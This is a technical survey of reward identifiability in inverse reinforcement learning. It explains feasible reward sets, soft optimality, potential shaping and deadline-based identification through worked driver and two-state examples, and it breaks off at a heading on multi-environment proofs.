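# Reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning and the role of training curricula

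## Basic concepts of inverse reinforcement learning and curricula

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes how engineers have used the inverse method to teach a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres and to predict taxi drivers' routes. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who introduced the problem, has also proposed it as a way to learn what people value. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and researchers who study reward identifiability ask how far behaviour can narrow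 them down.

Suppose a driver can take either of two roads to work. The coast road has a view and little traffic, the highway has no view and a lot of traffic, and she takes the coast road every day. She may like the scenery or she may dislike traffic. We cannot tell which from ordinary mornings, because both motives favour the same road. On a holiday, when tourists jam the coast road and the highway is empty, she would take the coast road if she likes scenery and the highway if she dislikes traffic.

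Let $w_s$ be the reward for a scenic road and $w_t$ the reward for a jammed one, which is negative if the driver dislikes jams. On an ordinary morning, the coast road has reward $w_s$ and the highway $w_t$, so her choice depends on the difference $w_s - w_t$. On a holiday, the coast road has reward $w_s + w_t$ and the highway 0, so her choice depends on the sum. Suppose a driver who cares only about scenery has weights $(w_s, w_t) = (1, 0)$ and one who cares only about avoiding traffic has weights $(0, -1)$. Both prefer the coast road by 1 on ordinary mornings, but on holidays the scenery-lover prefers the coast road by 1 and the traffic-hater prefers the highway by 1.

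Inverse reinforcement learning is also used in large real-world systems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters that researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

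### Environments, policies and rewards

An environment is everything in a decision problem except the reward: the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the states where it may start, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses the word in nearly the same sense but leaves out the start states. Adding a reward function $r(s,a)$, or $r(s)$ if only the state matters, turns the environment into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice.

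A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$; at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value function is the expected discounted return from a given state, and the action-value function $Q$ is the same quantity when the agent takes a particular action first:

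$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

In these terms, the holiday changes the driver's environment but not her reward function. Choosing the coast road used to lead to a scenic, free-flowing state and now leads to a scenic, jammed one.

### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem informally. An observer must find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. Many later formulations drop the variety of circumstances and assume a single environment. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell wanted computational models of human and animal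 behaviour, and he argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the goal behind it may still apply. *Behaviour cloning* copies actions without inferring any reward, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses an expert's routes through a city to contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its mathematical form. They took a known environment and an optimal policy and characterised every reward function under which that policy is optimal. For a reward vector $R$ with one entry per state, the condition is

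$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under the policy. The inequality holds when, in every state, the demonstrator's action leads to successors at least as valuable on average as any other action's. (The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the learner observes, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of its states and actions.)

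The feasible reward set contains every reward that passes this test, or the corresponding test for another model of behaviour. Under Ng and Russell's test, which assumes a perfectly optimal agent, the all-zero reward is always in the set because it makes every policy optimal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the stricter goal of finding a reward under which the expert is *uniquely* optimal. This excludes the all-zero reward, but both explanations of the driver's behaviour remain possible.

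Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, leaves an optimal agent's choices unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh compare the multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars. A reward is identifiable up to a class of changes if any two rewards in the feasible set differ only by changes in that class. In practice, it matters whether the class contains only harmless changes or also changes that alter behaviour in other environments.

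### Two models of behaviour

To reason from behaviour to reward, an observer needs a behavioural model, a rule for how rewards produce actions. The older one is perfect optimality. The agent picks an action that maximises $Q^*(s,a)$, where

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

This model suits the driver who takes the coast road every day, but each observation of her choice shows only which road has the higher value, not how much higher it is.

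Soft optimality is the usual alternative. Here the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its policy, $H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when it spreads its choices evenly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the resulting behaviour one state at a time. The agent chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a)+H(q)$. With a multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, the first-order condition is $Q(s,a)-\log q_a-1-\eta=0$, so $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Normalising gives

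$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$ now uses this soft $V$. Better actions are more probable and none has probability zero. A weight $\sigma$ on the entropy bonus divides the exponent by $\sigma$; as it shrinks towards zero the agent becomes perfectly optimal, and as it grows the agent chooses at random.

Economists reached the same formula by another road. They suppose that the agent always picks its best option but that each option also carries a random private payoff, invisible to the observer. Kang proves that, with suitably scaled payoffs, records of states and actions cannot tell the two accounts apart. (Whether real human error has this shape is another matter.)

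Soft-optimal behaviour reveals more than optimal behaviour because the log of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the gap between their $Q$ values. Suppose the driver is soft-optimal and today's road doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Ignoring any discount on the drive itself, a gap of 1 means she takes the coast road on 73% of ordinary mornings, whether she is the scenery-lover or the traffic-hater. The observer learns the size of $w_s-w_t$ but still nothing about $w_s+w_t$.

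### How algorithms settle on one reward

Most applications need a single reward function, so an algorithm has to pick one from the feasible set. Whatever determines this choice is the algorithm's tie-breaking rule, which may be an explicit criterion or something nobody chose deliberately, such as the initial values used in training. The descriptions of four well-known methods below follow Rawat and Rust; the driver calculations are added for illustration.

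*Maximum margin* is Ng and Russell's own proposal for choosing among the rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal. It selects those under which the policy beats the alternatives by the most, with limits on how large rewards may be. If the driver's two weights must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin on ordinary mornings comes from $(1,-1)$, which describes a driver who likes scenery as much as they dislike traffic. This matches neither of the original explanations, and it makes the two roads equally good on a holiday. Ziebart and colleagues later objected that real demonstrations are noisy and need not beat every alternative by a clear margin.

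*Maximum entropy* methods, which Ziebart and colleagues developed, describe each run by its features, such as miles of scenery or minutes of traffic. They look for the most random policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. The solution is a soft-optimal policy, and the reward weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints. To find them, the algorithm computes the soft-optimal policy for its current weights, compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's, and moves each weight in proportion to the mismatch. The entropy criterion selects one policy among those that match, but it need not select one reward among those that produce that policy, so the reward that training finds can depend on the starting weights. For a driver who takes the coast road 73% of the time, training that starts from $(0,0)$ moves the two weights by equal and opposite amounts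 and ends at $(0.5,-0.5)$. Training that starts from $(1,0)$ finds no mismatch and leaves the weights unchanged. Testing predictions on familiar roads does not expose this problem. Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips, which required the right policy but not necessarily the right reward.

*Bayesian* inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir, starts with a prior over candidate rewards and updates it on the demonstrations. The likelihood makes actions with higher $Q$ values exponentially more probable, although those values assume that the agent will act perfectly from then on. The output is a distribution over rewards, which the user can reduce to its mean or its peak. Where the data do not distinguish between rewards, the prior determines their relative probabilities. If the prior treats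 $w_s$ and $w_t$ as independent normal variables of equal variance, their sum is independent of their difference, and demonstrations from any number of ordinary mornings leave the belief about the sum unchanged. Of the four methods, this one shows most clearly what the data leave unresolved, provided the user reads the full distribution. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method corresponds to the peak of such a distribution under a particular prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

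*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues, trains two models against each other. A policy tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a classifier tries to tell the policy's transitions from the demonstrator's. The classifier scores each transition with

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator as $\exp f/(\exp f+\pi(a|s))$. After training, the user keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$, which is there to absorb potential shaping, a change of reward that leaves behaviour in a fixed environment as it was. The tie-breaking rule lies in the design of the networks, above all in restricting $g$ to depend on the state alone. With that restriction, deterministic transitions and a true reward that ignores actions, Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. If rewards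 depend on actions, changes in $g$ and $h$ can offset each other and the split is no longer unique.

Fu and colleagues also tested transfer, the use of a learned reward in a new environment. They disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The reward from AIRL let it learn a new crawling gait, while a policy from an earlier adversarial method, which imitates behavior without learning a separate transferable reward, failed completely. This is good evidence of transfer to this changed body, but it does not extend to the driver, whose ordinary mornings never include a road that is both scenic and jammed. The rival rewards differ only by a constant on the two kinds of road she does meet, so recovering the reward up to a constant would not distinguish them, and the reward on the holiday would depend on how the network extrapolates.

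For some purposes, the choice of tie-breaking rule hardly matters. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares the ambiguity in a data source with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. When the first exceeds the second, regret measures the damage as the true reward an agent loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. A system that mistakes the scenery-lover for a traffic-hater has zero regret on ordinary mornings and a regret of 1 on each holiday.

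### Too little data, and the wrong data

Arora and Doshi trace the ambiguity partly to the small number of demonstrations that a learner usually has. More demonstrations reduce that part of it. An observer who sees the driver take the coast road on 15 of 20 ordinary mornings would estimate $w_s-w_t$ at about 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.5. After 2,000 mornings in the same proportion, the error falls to about 0.05, but the observer has still learned nothing about the sum $w_s+w_t$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that, in general, the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. Proofs about identifiability therefore often assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's complete policy, so that any remaining ambiguity cannot be due to a small sample.

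The observer has not seen how the driver behaves in other situations, such as on a holiday. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, notes that the reward becomes identifiable if the human is fully rational and the learner can design a sequence of tasks for them. Someone planning training material can control both which tasks the sequence includes and the order in which they appear.

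A curriculum is a planned sequence of training material. Planning one involves environment selection, choosing the environments in which the learner sees demonstrations, and environment ordering, choosing the order in which the learner sees a fixed collection of environments or demonstrations. Adding holiday trips to the driver's record is selection, and it provides information about $w_s+w_t$ that no ordinary trip contains. Showing the learner the same trips with the holidays first is ordering. Ordering adds no observations, so any effect must come from how the algorithm processes the same data.

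To test whether the order of environments matters, one can keep the collection fixed and shuffle it. A schedule that introduces harder environments during training changes both the collection and the order, so a gain could come from either or both. Adaptive choice can also look like an effect of order when it is mostly an effect of selection. Amin and Singh let their learner pick environments one at a time, each after seeing the agent's behaviour in the last. The earlier observations help it pick well, but the constraints on the reward come from the environments it picks.

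Proofs establish which rewards are consistent with observed behaviour under a stated behavioural model. In simulations, the experimenter knows the true reward and can measure which reward an algorithm returns and how much regret results from using it. Studies of people test whether human choices fit the behavioural model, which determines how far the proofs and simulations apply to human values.

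## Proofs about demonstrations in a single environment

Even an observer who knows the demonstrator's complete policy and the environment's transition probabilities usually cannot narrow the feasible set to one reward. The set's size depends on the behavioural model and on what the observer assumes about the reward.

### Perfectly optimal demonstrators

Under Ng and Russell's condition, $(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$, each action the demonstrator doesn't take in a state imposes one linear inequality on the reward. These inequalities rule out some rewards, but they usually leave a full-dimensional region rather than a single point.

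Suppose an agent can move from any of three states, A, B and C, to any other, or stay where it is, and it always chooses A. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of state $s$ is $V(s)=R(s)+\gamma V(A)$, so choosing A is optimal exactly when $R(A)\ge R(B)$ and $R(A)\ge R(C)$. An observer cannot tell from this policy whether the agent prefers B to C, and so cannot predict where it will go if A becomes unavailable, however long they watch.

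Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes. The first two are constant rewards and shifts or rescalings that don't change behaviour, which they call *representational* unidentifiability. The third is behaviour that doesn't distinguish two rewards, such as B and C, that would lead to different choices in another environment. They call this *experimental* unidentifiability.

Shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not affect whether it satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities. If every state pays an extra $c$, the value of every state rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the differences between state values stay the same, and so does the left side of each inequality. Multiplying the reward by a positive number scales the left side without changing its sign. Both arguments hold in every environment. Amin and Singh also prove the converse, that two rewards with the same optimal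 policies in every environment can differ only by a shift and a positive scaling. They can therefore standardise every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In the three-state example, the experimental part of the ambiguity is the set of standardised non-constant rewards that fit, which are $(1,x,0)$ and $(1,0,x)$ for any $x$ between 0 and 1.

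Constant rewards need separate treatment because no amount of observation rules them out. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like an agent with a goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misclassify some agent with a goal. Amin and Singh define success as returning the true reward up to shift and scale, except when the true reward is constant, in which case the algorithm may return anything.

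If rewards can depend on actions as well as states, the feasible set is larger still. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point to degenerate solutions that reward the agent for copying the demonstrator. One such reward is 1 when the agent takes the action the demonstrator would have taken, and 0 otherwise. It makes the observed policy optimal in any environment, but it contains no information beyond the policy itself, so it transfers no better than behaviour cloning.

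### Soft-optimal demonstrators

In the three-state example, a soft-optimal demonstrator would occasionally visit both B and C, and would more often visit the one it prefers. The observer can infer the sizes of the gaps in value from these frequencies, and so gets equations instead of inequalities.

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards satisfy those equations. With an entropy weight of 1, a soft-optimal policy obeys $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ in terms of the reward and rearranging gives

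$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

Any reward that produces the policy must therefore have this form, where $V$ is that reward's soft value function. The observer knows $\log\pi$ but not $V$. The theorem shows that the policy places no restriction on $V$, because replacing $V$ with any function $v$ of the state gives a reward that produces the observed policy.

The proof has two steps. Let $r_v$ be the reward built from $v$. If we insert $v$ into the equation that defines the soft value function, we get

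$$\log\sum_a\exp\Big(r_v(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')\Big)=\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,e^{v(s)}=v(s),$$

since the action probabilities sum to one. So $v$ is a solution. To see that it is the only one, let $V$ be any solution and write $D(s)=V(s)-v(s)$. The same substitution gives

$$e^{D(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)D(s')\Big).$$

The right side is an average, so the largest value of $D$ is at most $\gamma$ times itself, and the smallest is at least $\gamma$ times itself. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the largest value cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative. So $D$ is zero everywhere, which makes $v$ the value function of $r_v$ and $\pi$ the policy that follows from it.

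Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy provides only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one value of $v$ for each state. For example, an environment with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknown rewards, and a perfectly known policy provides 400 equations. One of the 100 remaining degrees of freedom is harmless, since adding a constant to $v$ only adds a constant to the reward, but the other 99 change the reward by more than a constant.

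Compared with perfect optimality, this is progress. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that papers often illustrate the ambiguity with a constant reward that explains any behaviour, which gives the wrong impression for soft-optimal agents. For them a constant reward produces only the uniform policy. The scale of the reward is also fixed, provided the observer knows the weight on the entropy bonus. (If not, doubling both the reward and the weight leaves the policy unchanged, and researchers conventionally set the weight to 1.)

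The theorem applies to every policy that gives each action a positive probability, so with unrestricted rewards, no such policy in a single environment could show that a demonstrator was *not* soft-optimal. Some set of rewards perfectly fits even a demonstrator who makes systematic mistakes, a problem covered in a later section.

### A two-state example

Let the states be A and B, and let the agent either stay or go, where going always switches state. The discount factor is 0.5. The observer sees the agent choose each action half the time in both states, so $\log\pi(a|s)=\log 0.5=-0.693$ everywhere. Three choices of $v$, written as (value at A, value at B), give three rewards:

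| State and action | $v=(0,0)$ | $v=(2,0)$ | $v=(0,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 | −0.693 |
| A, go | −0.693 | 1.307 | −1.693 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, go | −0.693 | −1.693 | 1.307 |

For example, the reward for leaving A under $v=(2,0)$ is $-0.693+2-0.5\times 0=1.307$.

Under $v=(0,0)$, all four rewards are −0.693 and both next states have value zero, so every $Q$ value is −0.693 and the agent chooses each action half the time. Under $v=(2,0)$, the $Q$ values in A are $0.307+0.5\times 2=1.307$ for staying and $1.307+0.5\times 0=1.307$ for leaving. In B, they are $-0.693+0.5\times 0=-0.693$ for staying and $-1.693+0.5\times 2=-0.693$ for leaving. The two actions have equal $Q$ values in each state, so this agent also chooses each half the time. Its soft values are $\log(2e^{1.307})=2$ in A and $\log(2e^{-0.693})=0$ in B, which match $v=(2,0)$.

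The first agent is indifferent to everything. The second is better off in A than in B. It earns an extra 1 for leaving A, but B is worth 2 less, which the discount factor halves to a loss of 1. Strong preferences can therefore produce the same coin-toss behaviour as indifference when present gains and future losses cancel, although an observer would naturally guess indifference. Cao and colleagues note more generally that behaviour mixes immediate reward with preferences over future states, and that one environment offers no way to separate them.

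### Potential shaping

The free part of the reward, $v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell studied it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) from the opposite direction. They wanted to know how a trainer may add rewards to guide a learning agent without changing which policies are optimal. Their answer was to take any function of the state, called a potential, and pay the agent for discounted changes in it. (In their notation the potential is $-v$.)

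This works because the payments cancel along a run. If the agent passes through states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\ldots$, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(v(s_t)-\gamma v(s_{t+1})\big)=v(s_0).$$

When the added rewards are summed, every state's value cancels except the first, because each of the others appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change where it started, so the added rewards give it no reason to act differently. A trainer can therefore use them as hints without changing which behavior is best. But an observer cannot tell from the agent's behavior which of a whole family of rewards, differing only by such additions, it is optimizing.

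The theorem shows that a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy in one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping. A perfectly optimal demonstrator's policy leaves more ambiguity. In the three-state example, the rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) fit the policy equally well, but potential shaping cannot turn one into the other.

Economists had found the same gap before machine-learning researchers described it in these terms. Their models of dynamic discrete choice produce the same choice probabilities as soft optimality. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that these probabilities determine the *differences* in value between options. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that the data do not determine the payoffs themselves, even when the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random payoffs. The analyst must also fix the payoffs of one reference option to recover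 the rest. This leaves one unknown payoff per state, which corresponds to the $n$ free values of $v$.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

By the standard in Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 paper on invariance, a free choice of $v$ is harmless if every value of $v$ gives the same answer to the question the user cares about.

Questions about the original environment usually have the same answer whichever shaping terms we choose. The shaping terms add $v(s_0)$ to the return of every policy, so they cancel when we compare two policies from the same starting state. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, base an estimation method on this. They set $v$ to zero and treat $\log\pi$ itself as the reward. Although $\log\pi$ need not be the demonstrator's actual reward, it gives the correct difference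 in value between any two policies. They also use it to predict what happens when some of the agent's actions are removed, which is valid as long as the remaining actions lead where they did before. A hospital could use this approach to estimate how well doctors would do, by their own standards, if one treatment were withdrawn and the others still affected patients as before.

The guarantee fails once actions lead to different states. Suppose the door between A and B in the two-state example is locked, so that "go" now leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in A, and its true reward is the one for $v=(2,0)$. Always choosing "go" gives a reward of 1.307 per step, for a discounted total of 2.614, while always choosing "stay" gives a total of 0.614. A system that had learned the reward for $v=(0,2)$ would choose "stay", because its learned reward is 1 lower for "go" than for "stay",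 and its regret would be 2. With the door open, the same error causes no regret because all policies have equal return under the true reward.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds in *every* environment, because their shaping reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches next. The learner in the locked-door example instead stored a reward for each state and action, so it had already averaged over the next state using the old transition probabilities. If it had stored 0.307 for being in A and ending up in A, and 1.307 for being in A and ending up in B, both actions in A would give a reward of 0.307 once the door was locked, and the shaping would be harmless again.

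Cao and colleagues note that, in a fixed environment, a reward that depends on the state, action and next state can be replaced by one that depends only on the state and action, by averaging over the possible next states. This simplifies the proofs, but the two rewards can favor different behavior in an environment where actions have different effects. For example, if pressing "go" in state A always led to state B, an observer cannot tell whether the agent valued pressing "go" or reaching B.

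### Fixing a reference reward or dropping actions

An analyst can shrink the feasible set by assuming a value for the missing number in each state. Economists usually fix the reward of a reference action, such as buying nothing. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by letting the analyst fix the average reward of a reference policy in each state. This solves the problem if the analyst has good grounds for the value. In the two-state example, suppose staying has reward 0 in both states. The formula then gives $v=(1.386,1.386)$ and makes all four rewards 0. If the agent's true reward comes from $v=(2,0)$, this result is wrong by more than a constant, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the agent's behaviour.

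Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a least-squares criterion to choose one reward from the set. This gives them a well-defined target and lets them prove how quickly an estimate approaches it. They note that the criterion, which this report would call a tie-breaking rule, selects a representative reward but does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

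Assuming that rewards depend only on the state is a stronger kind of restriction, because behaviour can contradict it. If $r$ is the same for every action in a state, the formula for two actions $a$ and $b$ must give the same number, which requires

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a]-\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,b]\Big).$$

The observer now learns about $v$ from the choice probabilities. In the two-state example, equal probabilities imply that $v(A)=v(B)$, so the reward is constant and the agent really is indifferent. The rewards for $v=(2,0)$ and $v=(0,2)$ are ruled out because they depend on the action.

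Now suppose the agent stays in A 73% of the time. The log of the probability ratio is 1, so $v(A)-v(B)=2$, and the formula gives a reward that is 2 higher in A than in B. The same equation applied to state B predicts that the agent will leave B 73% of the time. If it chose at random in B instead, no state-only reward would fit its behaviour, and the observer would have to give up the assumption of either a state-only reward or soft optimality.

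Even when a state-only reward does fit, it may not be unique, because the agent only chooses among the states that its available actions lead to. For example, a commuter who works in one of two offices every day and sleeps in one of two flats every night never chooses between an office and a flat. She would behave the same if we added $c$ to the reward of both flats and subtracted $c/\gamma$ from the reward of both offices.

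Cao and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. With deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem for AIRL relies on a condition of this kind, but Cao and colleagues found that it did not state clearly what the available actions must do. This matters because, in an environment with a single action, random transitions may link all the states, but the demonstrator never makes a choice, so nothing about the reward can be learned from the demonstrations. For random transitions, Cao and colleagues prove the result when, in each state, the actions have as many independent effects as there are possible next states.

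The assumption that reward depends only on the state is often reasonable for a goal such as reaching a location. It is less plausible for people, who may care about how they do something as well as where they end up. For example, a driver who dislikes changing lanes has a reward that depends on the action.

### Using a deadline

A known deadline can help identify the reward, even when the reward may depend on actions. As the deadline approaches, the demonstrator has less time left to collect rewards, but the reward function stays the same, so its behavior reveals how it weighs immediate reward against future reward.

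Suppose the two-state agent starts in A and makes only two decisions, with no reward afterwards. An indifferent agent chooses at random both times. An agent with the reward for $v=(2,0)$ also chooses at random the first time, but at the second decision no future reward remains to offset the immediate one, so it chooses "go" with probability 73% in A and 27% in B.

The observer can work backwards from these numbers. The last decision shows that the reward for "go" is 1 higher than for "stay" in A and 1 lower in B. At the first decision the agent was indifferent even though leaving A gives 1 more reward than staying, so being in B with one decision left must be worth 2 less than being in A. These three differences determine all four rewards up to a constant.

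Kim and colleagues determined when this works for soft-optimal agents in any environment with deterministic transitions and a single starting state. The probability of each complete trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so comparing probabilities always gives the differences between trajectories' total rewards. They call this property *weak identifiability*. *Strong identifiability* means recovering the reward of each state and action up to a constant. It requires enough different trajectories to solve for the individual rewards, just as a shopper needs enough different receipts to work out the price of each item.

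Kim and colleagues express the requirement as a graph. Each node is a state-action pair, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second can directly follow the first. When every node can reach every other, the rewards are strongly identifiable over a long enough horizon if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows. The commuter's environment fails the test because all her loops have even length. An environment passes if it has even one action that leaves the agent where it is, because that action creates a loop of length 1. They therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences from its route through a maze to let the mouse stay still.

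This positive result can fail when transitions are random. In their counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent has no influence over where it goes, so it acts exactly like an agent that is indifferent between states. Cao and colleagues later extended the positive result to random transitions and to problems with a known final reward. Their extension requires the demonstrator's actions to have sufficiently varied effects on how much time it spends in each state.

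The proofs require the observer to know when the deadline falls and what the agent receives at the end, and to see how the agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. They also require the reward to stay the same throughout. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can change from one step to the next, a different function $v$ can be chosen freely for each time step, and the ambiguity returns in full.

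### Assuming simple changes over time

Some rewards change over time, as when an animal explores, then looks for water, then returns home. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay look for the simplest time-varying reward that explains such behaviour, using two definitions of "simplest" (*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, 2025).

The sparse version minimises the number of times the reward switches. Shehab and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending the current interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, then starting a new one. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. The low-rank version assumes that the reward is always a weighted sum of a few fixed features, such as closeness to home and closeness to water, with weights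 that change over time. The algorithm is not given the features. Finding the smallest number of features is hard, so they minimise a standard convex substitute, the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time.

They tested both methods on a grid of 25 cells with 50 time steps. For the sparse method, they generated rewards that switched five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches every time. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million trajectories to do as well. It found 3.5 switches on average with 1 million trajectories and about one with 200,000. The errors tended to be undercounts, so a small sample makes the demonstrator's reward look more constant than it is.

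The low-rank method also transferred well. Shehab and colleagues learned a reward in the open grid, used it in a grid with added barriers, and measured how well the resulting policy predicted the trajectories of an agent with the true reward. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for that agent's own policy and −1.324 and −1.355 for two earlier methods. In a grid with cells where the agent tends to get stuck, the low-rank method scored −1.244, compared with −1.222 for the agent's own policy and −1.278 and −1.328 for the earlier methods.

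These results are encouraging for cases in which the assumption holds. The experimenters built the true reward from two features, so it had the low-rank structure that the low-rank method assumes. The proof for the sparse method guarantees the fewest switches but not the true reward, because several rewards may explain the same interval and a demonstrator may switch rewards more often than needed to explain the behavior. Both methods use simplicity to choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, so their accuracy depends on how simple the demonstrator's reward actually is.

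### Continuous states and actions

Counting states and free values works for a grid but not for a robot arm, which can take infinitely many positions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the characterisation to soft-optimal demonstrators with a finite horizon and very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In this setting, two bounded rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes on sets of states and actions that the demonstrator has zero probability of visiting. Belomestny and colleagues prove a matching formula for discounted infinite-horizon problems with general states and finitely many actions.

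The finite-state theorem assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. In real demonstrations, some states may be unreachable from where the demonstrator starts. The demonstrator's behaviour then carries no information about rewards in those states, whichever behavioural model we use.

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for which combinations of weights the behaviour can reveal. It uses a matrix that measures how much the features vary with the demonstrator's choices. Any change in the weights that the matrix sends to zero is invisible in the demonstrations, and the set of invisible changes is the same whatever the true weights are. For the driver who takes the coast road on 73% of ordinary mornings, the matrix is approximately

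$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends (1, 1) to zero, so adding the same amount to $w_s$ and $w_t$ cannot be detected.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. They measure the error with the same matrix, so errors in the direction (1, 1) count as zero and the guarantee does not cover $w_s+w_t$.

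## Proofs about demonstrations in several environments

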